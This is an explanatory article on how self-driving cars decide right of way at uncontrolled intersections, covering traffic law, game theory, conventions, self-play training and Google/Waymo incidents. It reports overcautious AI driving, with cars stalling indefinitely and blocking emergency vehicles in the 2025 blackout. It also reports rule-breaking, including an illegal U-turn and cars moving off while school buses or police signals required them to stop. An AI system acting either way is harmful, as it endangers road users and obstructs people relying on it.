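# Self-driving cars at uncontrolled intersections: why they must follow human conventions and how they can learn them

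## Who goes first at an intersection: rules, conventions and self-play

An uncontrolled intersection has no traffic lights or signs, so a default rule or local custom decides who goes first. Most are on quiet residential streets or in the countryside. *Selection of Appropriate Control*, from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), suggests that a crossing can do without signs if drivers have a clear view along every approach and the connecting roads carry fewer than 400 vehicles a day. At a four-way stop (or all-way stop), every approach has a stop sign, and drivers halt at the line and then take turns, roughly in order of arrival. Four-way stops are common in North America but rare in Europe. "Unsignalized" is the wider term for crossings without lights. *Unsignalized Intersections*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), uses it for crossings with yield signs, with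 stop signs on the minor road only, and with stop signs on every approach.

Uncontrolled intersections are difficult for self-driving cars because the right time to go depends on when other drivers think it is right to go. A car can get this wrong in three ways. Its software may have practised against copies of itself and learned a way of taking turns that people do not use. It may strictly follow a traffic rule where people bend it. Or it may be so cautious that it rarely takes its turn. A passenger in a car that will not move cannot tell which problem is the cause, but each needs a different fix.

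### The priority rules, and where they run out

Right of way is the priority that a rule or custom gives one road user over another. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, in the *2024 California Code*, requires a driver approaching an intersection to yield to any vehicle that has already entered it from another road. If two vehicles enter at the same time, the driver on the left must yield to the vehicle on the immediate right, and the same tie-break applies at a four-way stop. The section does not cover left turns across oncoming traffic. Under the *California Driver's Handbook*, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles writes for learners, a driver turning left must yield to any approaching vehicle close enough to be dangerous.

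The handbook also has a simpler rule that the first vehicle to arrive goes first, whereas priority under the statute depends on which vehicle enters the intersection first. If two cars reach their stop lines a second apart, one has arrived first but neither has entered. The difference is usually harmless because the first car to arrive is also the first to enter. But if a driver goes out of turn, the one who has waited longer must yield to the car already in the intersection. The DMV advises drivers never to assume that others will give them the right of way.

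In Germany, section 8 of the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), the road traffic regulations published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, gives priority at crossings without priority signs to whoever comes from the right, regardless of who arrives first. California uses the right-hand rule only to break ties. A Californian who reaches such a crossing in Stuttgart just ahead of a car on the right, and goes first, would therefore be taking that car's priority. Section 9 adds that a turning driver must let oncoming vehicles through.

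Both rules work for two cars, but neither determines who should go first when there is a car on each of four approaches at the same time. California's tie-break covers only two vehicles. The German rule, read literally, requires all four drivers to wait, because each has another car on the right.

Three cars may be enough for a standstill. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) staged one in virtual reality as part of a test of light signals on self-driving cars. Each of their 40 participants drove up to a German crossing without signs, intending to turn left. A car with a human driver stood on the right and a self-driving car stood opposite, both with their left indicators on. The researchers reason that each of the three has to wait for another: the participant for the car on the right, that car for the one on its own right, and the car opposite for oncoming traffic. The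 last step is debatable, because under section 9, two oncoming left-turners also pass in front of each other, which arguably frees the car opposite. If the participant were going straight on, all three would clearly have to wait, though few people work this out while driving.

One driver may see a tie where another sees a clear lead, because no two cars arrive at exactly the same instant and each driver judges the gap from a different position. Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston (2025), in *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, note that drivers interpret right-of-way rules of thumb inconsistently. They also wrote the rules into a program and ran it through 60 simulated crossings. The program gave way to pedestrians, then to earlier arrivals, then to the right-hand car on a tie, and it checked for left-turn conflicts before it went. It avoided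 a collision in 61.7% of runs and, as one would expect, did very badly on simultaneous arrivals. Three planners that worked with probabilities about the other vehicles avoided one in 93% to 99%. The test was harsh, with noisy sensors throughout and, in about a third of the scenes, extra ties, drivers who ran the stop and pedestrians who stepped out, so the 61.7% can't be used to estimate how often a rule-following car would crash in a real town.

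Writing more rules has limited benefit because the number of possible route combinations grows quickly with the number of cars. Four cars that can each turn left, turn right or go straight have 81 combinations. *Unifying Decision-Making and Trajectory-Planning in Unsignalized Intersections Using Time-Varying Potential Fields* (Costa, Cerrito and colleagues, 2026) gives this growth as the reason purely rule-based decisions scale badly.

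When the rules don't settle who goes first, human drivers signal with their cars and their hands. A driver claims the turn by creeping over the line and gives it up by waving the other driver on or, in effect, by hesitating. Drawing on earlier studies, Colley and colleagues report that people often use gestures and eye contact to resolve doubts about priority, but seldom need to, because they can usually infer another driver's intention from the car's motion. Motion is least informative when a car slows down, because the driver may be yielding, approaching carefully or unsure. In their experiment, participants felt safer and needed less mental effort when a pulsing light band signalled "I am yielding".

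German law formally recognizes these signals. A driver who has to wait must show early that they will do so, especially by driving at a moderate speed, and may edge into the intersection if the view is blocked. A driver with priority must give it up if the situation requires, but others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with that driver. A car programmed with only the priority rules does none of this, which is roughly why a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop in 2009.

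### A game between two cars

In *Coordination*, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) models the crossroads as a game between two drivers, who each either slow down or keep going. If one slows, both get through and the one who slowed loses a little time. If both slow, they reach the crossing without having settled who goes first, which is worse for both. If neither slows, they crash. The numbers below are made up, but they rank the outcomes in this order. In each cell, the first number is for the driver of car A.

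| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −100, −100 | 2, 1 |
| **Car A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. The game in the table has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In one, A goes and B waits. A's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if A waited instead, and B's would drop from 1 to −100 if B went, so neither gains by switching. By the same reasoning, A waiting and B going is also an equilibrium. Each driver would rather go first, but both prefer either equilibrium to a standoff.

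That last point distinguishes the crossroads from the better-known game of Chicken. In the version of Chicken (or Hawk-Dove) that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) describes, a player who backs down does better if the opponent backs down too. At a crossing, the driver who waits wants the other one to go, because otherwise both have stopped for nothing. Each driver would prefer to go first, but both care much more about settling the order.

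Suppose nothing distinguishes the two drivers, so both have to follow the same strategy. If both always go, they crash, and if both always wait, neither gets through. Neither of these is an equilibrium. The remaining possibility is a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes with probability *p*. A driver is willing to randomise only if going and waiting have the same average payoff. A driver who goes gets 2 if the other waits and −100 if the other goes, for an average of 2(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. A driver who waits gets 1 if the other goes and 0 otherwise, for an average of *p*. Setting the two averages equal gives *p* = 2/103, a little under 2%.

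This works badly at an intersection. Both drivers wait in (101/103)² of encounters, about 96%. They crash in about one encounter in 2,650, and the average payoff is 2/103, barely above zero. If they kept choosing at random with these odds, it would take about 26 rounds on average for anyone to move, and roughly one in a hundred of those first moves would be a collision. If the payoff for a crash were −1,000 instead of −100, *p* would fall to 2/1003 and the drivers would wait even longer.

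Drivers can solve this by basing the choice on a difference between them that both can see, such as position. Under "right-hand car first", the driver on the right goes and the driver on the left waits. A driver who is on the right in half of all encounters gets 2 in those and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.5, with no crashes or standoffs. "Left-hand car first" also averages 1.5. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because a shared cue links the players' actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives traffic lights as an example. At a crossing without lights, the drivers need a cue from their own situation, such as who is on the right.

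### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of such arrangements in *Convention* (1969), building on Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Lewis took from Schelling the idea of a coordination problem, in which people can fit their actions together in several mutually beneficial ways. A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity in how a group handles a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to, and prefers that all conform, provided that nearly all do. People would also have preferred to conform to some other regularity if the rest had. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. According to *Convention for One* (2026), this is still arguably the received view in philosophy.

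"Right-hand car first" and "left-hand car first" both pass these tests. Because the choice between them is arbitrary, an outsider can't work out which one a town follows by reasoning about cars, roads and collisions, and has to observe how people drive there.

Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause of the definition. Tyler Burge denies that people must know of an alternative, since an isolated community may think its language is the only possible one and still speak it by convention. In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, Sugden (2005) treats a convention as a stable habit that, once established, can resist newcomers who try to start another. In a later chapter, Sugden keeps one condition for any convention, that following the rule is in each person's interest provided the others follow it. Sugden adds that a rule tends to acquire moral force when almost everyone follows it and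 each follower has an interest in others doing the same. That fits the indignation of drivers who lose their turn at a four-way stop.

A group settles on a convention partly because it resembles conventions the group already has. Collins, in *Spontaneous order*, quotes Sugden on a bridge wide enough for only one vehicle. When he first came to it, Sugden reasoned by analogy with "first come, first served" and guessed that the driver nearer the bridge when the two saw each other would have priority. He was right. At an unfamiliar crossing, a person can draw on a lifetime of queuing, but software has such analogies only if its programming or training supplied them.

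Researchers who train software mostly use a simpler definition of convention. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) defines a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. Two conventions are incompatible if the players are no longer in equilibrium when one of them follows the first convention and the rest follow the second. This definition leaves out what people believe about one another, so it can apply to a program as well as to a driver.

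In the two-car game, a newcomer who follows "right-hand car first" in a town where everyone else follows "left-hand car first" averages −50 per encounter, because the two conventions are incompatible. In half the encounters the newcomer is on the right, so both cars go and crash, for a payoff of −100. In the other half the newcomer is on the left and both cars wait, for a payoff of 0. The table shows the newcomer's average payoff for each pairing and includes a driver who always waits.

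| Newcomer's rule | Town: right-hand car first | Town: left-hand car first |
|---|---|---|
| **Right-hand car first** | 1.5 | −50 |
| **Left-hand car first** | −50 | 1.5 |
| **Always wait** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bottom row shows the overcautious car, which never crashes in this game and scores the same in either town. It holds up traffic in half of its encounters, which is a different kind of problem from following the wrong convention.

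Some caution is sensible, though. A driver on the right who is unsure of the local custom should go only if the chance that the town follows "right-hand car first" is above 101/103, or about 98%. Below that, the risk of a crash outweighs the gain from going. Creeping forward makes sense here because the driver can find out whether the other car will yield and still brake if it keeps coming.

### What self-play can and cannot promise

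In reinforcement learning, a program drives in a simulator, gaining points for progress and losing them for collisions. After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the program so that moves that led to higher scores become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does. Training mostly happens in simulation because the method typically needs far more experience than a human learner does. In self-play, the other road users in the simulation are copies of the same policy, or policies that train alongside it. They all improve together, and nobody has to record or describe how people drive.

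In the two-car game, the self-play copies at first go about half the time and crash constantly, so they learn to wait. Going becomes the better choice again for the right-hand car once left-hand cars go in fewer than 2 of 103 encounters, and vice versa. Suppose that around this point left-hand cars happen to go slightly less often than right-hand cars. Going then brings a higher reward from the right than from the left, so right-hand cars go more. This makes waiting the better choice on the left, and the difference grows until the right-hand car always goes first. If right-hand cars had happened to go slightly less often instead, the copies would have settled on "left-hand car first". Both conventions give a reward of 1.5, so nothing in training favours the one used in the town where the car will drive.

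Self-play has had some of its best-known successes in board games such as Go, where a theorem supports its use. These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, and that in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium strategy secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. The program therefore doesn't need to find the same equilibrium that a human champion learned.

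To prove this, let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the first player's score when the first plays *a* and the second plays *b*. The second player's score is the negative of this. Let (*a*, *b*) and (*a′*, *b′*) be two equilibria, and suppose the first player plays *a* while the second plays *b′*. Since *b* is the second player's best reply to *a*, switching to *b′* can't lower the first player's score, so *u*(*a*, *b′*) is at least *u*(*a*, *b*). Since *a′* is the first player's best reply to *b′*, *u*(*a*, *b′*) is at most *u*(*a′*, *b′*). Hence *u*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *u*(*a*, *b′*) ≤ *u*(*a′*, *b′*). Swapping the roles of the two equilibria gives *u*(*a′*, *b′*) ≤ *u*(*a′*, *b*) ≤ *u*(*a*, *b*). All four scores must then be equal, so each player scores the same in a mixed pairing as in either equilibrium.

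The first step fails at the crossing because it relies on one player's loss being the other's gain, and in a collision both lose. That is how a mixed pairing can score −50 when each convention scores 1.5 on its own. A driver could still choose a strategy with a guaranteed minimum, as in the game of Go, but the car would almost never move. The best such strategy is to go with probability 1/103 and otherwise wait, which secures an average of 2/103 against any other driver.

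None of this matters if the copies only ever meet each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that research on teams of learning agents usually assumes this, so the agents get the payoffs of whatever equilibrium they found. The assumption fails when a car leaves the simulator. Their example is a fleet that never crashes in training and then drives on the wrong side of the road. Cross-play, which tests a policy with partners it did not train with, exposes the problem. In the table of newcomers and towns, a self-play score is always one of the two entries of 1.5, while a cross-play score can be the −50.

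Behavioural cloning instead uses recordings of human drivers to train a policy to predict the action that the person took in each situation. The policy learns the local convention without anyone having to specify it, because the recorded drivers were following it. This takes a lot of data, since the recordings have to cover enough situations for the policy to drive well. Choosing between conventions takes much less. In the two-car game, a single recorded encounter in which the right-hand car goes first is enough to rule out "left-hand car first", though the policy can't learn to steer or brake from it.

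Lerer and Peysakhovich study cases where there are too few data to clone a good driver, but where the data may still be enough to guide self-play to the right equilibrium. They assume that the people on the road have already settled on one stable convention. That is a safe assumption about which side of the road to drive on, but less safe at an uncontrolled crossing if Tiwari and colleagues are right that drivers there read the same rules in different ways.

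## Google and Waymo cars at four-way stops, 2009 to 2026

In a 2009 test, a Google self-driving car could not get through a four-way stop, according to *Google’s Driverless Cars Run Into Problem* (The New York Times, September 2015). The car kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely and let it go, but they kept inching forward, looking for an advantage.

Google's engineers had programmed the test cars to follow traffic law exactly, so the cars' behaviour at stop signs came from hand-written rules, not from self-play.

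### Why the car never got its turn

Waiting for everyone to stop works well when the other drivers obey the sign. Each driver stops at the line, and the car detects that they are stationary, works out whose turn it is, and goes when its own turn comes. The others wait because they are following the same order.

Suppose the Google car reaches its line first and a second car rolls up on the right, slows to walking pace and never quite stops. The program's condition for going is not met, so the Google car stands still. The second driver sees it standing there, concludes that it is giving way, and goes. By then a third car has rolled up on the left, and the same thing happens. The Google car can keep waiting for as long as traffic keeps coming.

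A busy crossing makes this worse. If three other cars are each completely still half the time, independently of one another, all three are still at once only an eighth of the time. If each is still a fifth of the time, that falls to 1/125 of the time.

California's priority rule would not have helped the car either, because a driver who creeps in out of turn gains priority over the one who waited. The rule also doesn't require drivers to wait until all the others have stopped, so the Google car was stricter than the law in that respect. It failed partly because it followed rules literally and partly because it was cautious. Its program was based on the assumption that people would stop because the sign requires it, and it kept the car from moving until they had.

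Donald Norman, who directed the Design Lab at the University of California, San Diego, told the Times that the real problem was that the car was "too safe". He thought self-driving cars had to learn the right amount of aggression, which depended on the culture. If so, engineers can't derive that amount from the vehicle code.

### Inching forward

Google's remedy by 2014 was to have its cars inch forward decisively when their turn came at a four-way stop, so that other drivers didn't try to beat them through the intersection. *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) reported this behavior in a fleet of about 20 cars that had covered nearly every street in Mountain View, California. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led a team that fixed problems found in road tests, said that if a car always yields, "basically everybody will just stomp on you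 all day". He said the cars needed to be assertive, though not aggressive.

The two-car game from the previous section helps to explain why this works. In that game, a driver should go only if the chance that the other car will also go is below 2 in 103, or about 2%. A car that stands still until everyone has stopped keeps that chance close to zero, so other drivers do best to go ahead of it. If it creeps forward and they start to think the chance is 5%, they do better to wait. Even a small chance is enough to make waiting the better choice because a collision is so much worse than a short delay.

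Courtney Hohne, a project spokeswoman, told the Times that the program let the car assert its turn this way while it looked for signs that others were allowing it to go.

John Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that a machine could fully take part, because people settle who goes first through eye contact. "Where are the eyes in an autonomous vehicle?" he asked. The research that Colley and colleagues reviewed suggests this is a smaller obstacle, since other drivers can usually tell enough from a car's motion, and a self-driving car can still creep forward.

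Google extended the approach in 2015. Fortune, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the company was designing its cars to cut corners, creep at stop signs and pause less often. Earlier versions had stopped completely at every stop sign, braked at minor threats and never crossed a double yellow line. The newer ones would edge over the line to pass a parked car or a slow mail truck. The project's leader, Chris Urmson, had said in July that the cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be".

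Cars can legally creep forward after a full stop, but they can't roll through without stopping. Fortune's summary doesn't make clear whether the cars stopped completely first. The difference became important later, when Tesla programmed its software to roll through stop signs.

Fortune linked the cars' earlier caution to collisions. Human drivers had rear-ended a Google car in 12 of the fleet's 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars braked unexpectedly. The evidence for this link is thin, because Fortune gave no comparable share for human-driven cars on the same streets, and in one well-documented case the software was probably not to blame. On 20 August 2015, a Google car slowed for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the employee behind the wheel then braked by hand, and a sedan hit the car from behind. Google told the Times that the software alone might have braked less hard and left the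 sedan more room, but that it was impossible to say whether this would have prevented the crash.

Dmitri Dolgov, head of software for Google's self-driving car project, said the work had shown that human drivers needed to be "less idiotic".

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

The Google project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, that carries paying passengers in driverless cars. Its cars were still known for politeness when it expanded in San Francisco. Bindley (2025) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that a Waymo car that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other go first. This is close to how the driver who always waits behaves in the two-car game.

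In 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that the cars had become pushier, and Waymo confirmed that it had been making them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the change was necessary for expanding the service in the city because the streets get so busy. Ludwick said a car that is too passive becomes disruptive. It delays its own passenger and the people behind it, and some drivers learn to take advantage of it.

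In one of Bindley's examples, a Waymo at a four-way stop with several lanes in the Pacific Heights district accelerated together with the car beside it instead of waiting for its own turn. Many human drivers do this too, because the neighbouring car shields them from cross traffic. But strict turn-taking doesn't allow it, and a driver on the cross street who expects only one car may be surprised. Seconds later the Waymo changed lanes without signalling.

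Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown and once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. After the change, she found that they handled traffic as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better, though they sometimes passed other cars uncomfortably close. Waymo's confirmation leaves little doubt about the direction of the change, but its size is hard to judge because these are a few people's impressions and nobody in the report counted how often the cars yielded before and after.

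People outside the cars were less comfortable. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. He said he preferred the cars when they followed traffic law strictly. Another resident, Cossette Drossler, had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at a stop sign without stopping. Drossler does this herself on empty streets and doesn't want to be stuck behind a car that won't, but she doubts that a Waymo can judge when it is safe. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of the city, saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. They pulled it over but could not issue a ticket, because California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver.

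Waymo replied that it designs its cars to come to a full stop and respect the rules of the road. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents but argued that rules can conflict. A driver must not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, so a driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck has to break one rule or the other. This is a fair defence of going round the truck, but not of the forbidden U-turn, because no other rule required the car to turn.

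The company also pointed to its safety record, reporting 100 million driverless miles in five cities and 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the company's figure for the reduction in serious crashes as 95% by September 2026. This figure would probably have fallen if assertive driving had made serious crashes much more common. But it covers every kind of road and manoeuvre, and collisions at four-way stops mostly happen at low speed, so it doesn't show whether the cars now take turns more or less safely than before. It also doesn't measure how often pedestrians have to step back.

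School buses raise a more specific safety concern. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped for such a bus, or were about to, and then set off again before it had switched off its lights or folded back its stop arm. In the same passage, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars from impeding public buses and school buses. This illustrates the risk in teaching a car to keep out of the way, though it doesn't prove that the push for assertiveness caused the violations. Waymo updated its software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, since most of the violations had come after it, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal,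 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. But many of the cars halted at intersections with their hazard lights blinking and blocked traffic.

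Three days later, Waymo explained what had happened in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, or roughly seven per car if all 1,000 were on the road. At some of them, a car would first send a request for a remote worker to confirm that going was the safest choice. The worker sends advice, which the car normally follows, but doesn't steer. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting for replies.

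The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could apply the rule. They don't give a success rate, because the post doesn't include the number of crossings that went wrong. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Waymo still wouldn't tell the state's regulators how many cars had stalled.

Chinmay Jain, a director of product at Waymo, later told the city's supervisors that the cars had handled the early stages of the blackout without many problems, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening they had met many more dark signals and sent many more requests. Jain attributed the difficulty to the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach" to intersections where the signals were fully dark.

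A modest rise in demand can turn short waits for remote help into long ones. Suppose the remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour. If 90 come in, most cars wait only briefly. If 120 come in, the backlog grows by 20 an hour, and after five hours a car that asks for help joins a queue of 100 and waits an hour. These numbers are invented, but any staff of fixed size has a limit above which the backlog grows. The requests also arrive together, because the cars all run similar software and meet the same unusual situation on the same evening. Human drivers at a dark signal may be just as unsure, but they don't have to wait for remote help because each decides alone.

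A stalled car can also stall others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from that Saturday showed some robotaxis blocking others. To clear such a jam, Waymo may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system handles each car's request separately. Smith had seen remote requests handled poorly elsewhere in the industry, and he warned that this could cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

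The four-way-stop rule also assumes some order. One stranded passenger, an engineer named Riva, told Fortune (2025) that many people had been crossing the street on foot because there were no traffic lights, and guessed that the car didn't know what to do. If that was the reason, the car was in much the same position as the one in 2009, with a correct rule about whose turn it was, waiting for a gap that the people around it never left. The rule no longer applied at some crossings, where police officers were directing traffic by hand.

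Several experts initially suspected that the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from the remote staff. Smith also raised this possibility, and suggested that the cars might have rejected whatever advice they received. Waymo instead pointed to the backlog of requests, though its post doesn't address mobile coverage. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the cars' software generated the requests. Either way, the cars had the same rule as everyone else, and the cause was excessive caution rather than a foreign convention.

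Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that stopped Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to ask him or her to take the cars off the streets. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday. It later acknowledged a "small number of instances" of obstruction. At a later hearing, the city's emergency department said it had made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

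### What Waymo changed and what critics wanted

Waymo's software update lets the company tell its whole fleet about a regional outage. A car that then reaches a dark signal doesn't need to contact remote staff, as Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo was presumably willing to drop this check because a car should expect dark signals in a district without power, whereas a single one on an ordinary day could be a local fault or a mistake by the car's sensors.

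This should shorten the queue by preventing most of the requests. It helps less when a car faces a continuous stream of pedestrians, because a car that knows about the outage still needs a gap. The company's message also has to reach the cars, and an earthquake could take down the mobile network along with the power. Koopman called the blackout a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, disagreed that the blackout was a rare case nobody could have planned for, because "California loses power all the time".

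Experts urged regulators to set rules for remote operations, Roy (2025) reported for Reuters in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency planning that assumes lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and recovery crews, and roads blocked by the robotaxis themselves. They wanted local officials to take part because those officials often know the streets best and have the least power over the companies. Koopman proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite the city.

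Smith also wants to change SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of automation. Under the standard, a level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a reasonably safe state, called a minimal risk condition, without human help, while a level 3 car may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that the standard should set minimum requirements for a stop to count as a minimal risk condition. A car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, would then arguably belong in level 3. That label would be awkward for a company whose business depends on driverless cars. The change would also discourage designers from treating a stop as the safe response whenever the car is uncertain.

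Another question was who should move stranded cars. At the city hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption, and both sides agreed that first responders were doing too much of this work, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City officials said that removing the cars was not the city's job. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked companies and others how the stoppages had affected police, fire and other emergency services. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, replied on behalf of those departments.

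### When an officer directs the traffic

An officer directing traffic at an intersection overrides both the signal and the four-way-stop rule. On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with the federal regulator, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections with manual traffic control. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reproduces a company statement that confirms the date and subject of both. The second recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo had already completed on 6 November.

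The recall followed a collision. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two accounts suggest that the car obeyed a signal to stop, then set off again when it lost sight of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the instruction still applied. To do the same, a car has to remember the instruction and have some way to decide when it no longer applies, such as when the officer makes a new gesture or walks away.

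This is nearly the reverse of the failure in 2009. The Google car waited for a cue that never came, while the Waymo apparently moved before it had one, as other Waymos had done beside school buses. Neither Waymo's statement nor the news reports link the collision to assertive driving or to the update after the blackout, so a connection should not be assumed. The two situations do overlap, though, because police took over some of the intersections where signals failed in December 2025. A car that crosses dark signals more decisively therefore has an even greater need to notice an officer and remember the officer's instructions.

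Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this was always going to be the hard part, because people improvise an order when the usual one breaks down. Waving another driver ahead at a stop sign is a small example. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A car that obeyed only uniformed police would get stuck when a road worker or helpful bystander directed it, but under a looser rule any stranger could send it into cross traffic.

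## A traffic game in which self-play may pick the wrong side of the road

The Google car's trouble in 2009 came from hand-written rules. Lerer and Peysakhovich, then at Facebook AI Research, were the first to show clearly that self-play can also leave a car following different conventions from the drivers around it. Their paper, released in 2018 and published in 2019, used a simple traffic game. The remedy they proposed, observationally augmented self-play (OSP), adds a few recorded moves of the existing drivers to the training.

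### Ten drivers on a grid

In the game, ten agents start at random points on the edge of a grid. At each step, an agent moves in one of the four compass directions or stands still. It can see where its goal is and which other agents are nearby, but not the whole grid. An agent that reaches its goal earns 1 point and gets a new goal. It loses 0.1 points for hitting a wall and 5 points for hitting another agent.

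When the full collision penalty applied from the start of training, the agents tended to learn never to move, much as drivers in the two-car game almost always wait when nothing distinguishes one from the other. The researchers avoided this by raising the penalty gradually over the first 400,000 of 800,000 training episodes.

The researchers ran the training 20 times. The agents learned to navigate traffic, but in some runs they kept to the left and in others to the right. The researchers then placed an agent from one run among nine from another. It did well if the nine used the same side as it did and badly if they didn't. As in the two-car game, chance events early in training must have determined which side each group adopted.

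These are incompatible conventions in the sense defined earlier. Let *π* and *π′* be two lists of policies, one for each driver, and let each list be an equilibrium from every starting state. They are incompatible if the mixed list (*π*ᵢ, *π′*₋ᵢ), in which driver *i* follows *π* and everyone else follows *π′*, is not an equilibrium. The definition doesn't measure how much damage the mismatch does. Incompatible conventions could delay a newcomer by only a second or two, but in the traffic game the newcomer meets oncoming cars head-on.

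Lerer and Peysakhovich describe the two conventions only by which side of the road the cars drive on. They don't report whether the runs also differed in who gave way where two paths crossed, which is the issue at an uncontrolled intersection. The same mechanism should apply to right of way, because "right-hand car first" and "left-hand car first" are also mirror images, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

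### Adding recorded moves to self-play

Suppose a designer has a small set of recordings from the place where the car will drive. Each is a pair (*s*, *a*), where *s* is the situation a driver was in and *a* is what the driver did. In principle, the designer could list every equilibrium of the game and pick the one that makes the recordings most likely, but there is no practical way to list them all for a game of realistic size.

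OSP instead changes what each agent tries to maximise during self-play:

*V*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ, *π*₋ᵢ) + *λ* Σ log *π*ᵢ(*a* | *s*)

The first term is the ordinary self-play reward that agent *i* can expect from its policy *π*ᵢ when the others follow theirs, *π*₋ᵢ, with later rewards counting slightly less. The second is the log-likelihood of the recordings. For each recorded pair, *π*ᵢ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the move the driver made. Its logarithm is close to 0 if the policy is nearly certain of that move, −0.7 if the probability is one half, and −4.6 if it is one in a hundred. This term therefore heavily penalizes a policy that almost rules out what people do. The number *λ*, which was 1 in all the experiments, sets how much the recordings count relative to the reward.

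The reward applies in every situation that comes up in the simulator, so it teaches the agent to steer around others and reach its goal. The recordings matter most early in training, when the agents have no settled habit, although they apply only in the situations they contain. If a few recorded moves make some agents slightly more likely to keep right, keeping right becomes slightly safer for the rest, and ordinary self-play then strengthens the habit.

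Forcing agents to match recordings can also create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. In an example from the paper, five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. Normally they all end up on A or all on B. If one agent must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them gains by switching. To prevent this, *λ* can shrink towards zero during training, so that only the reward counts by the end. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a fixed *λ* didn't cause this problem in their games.

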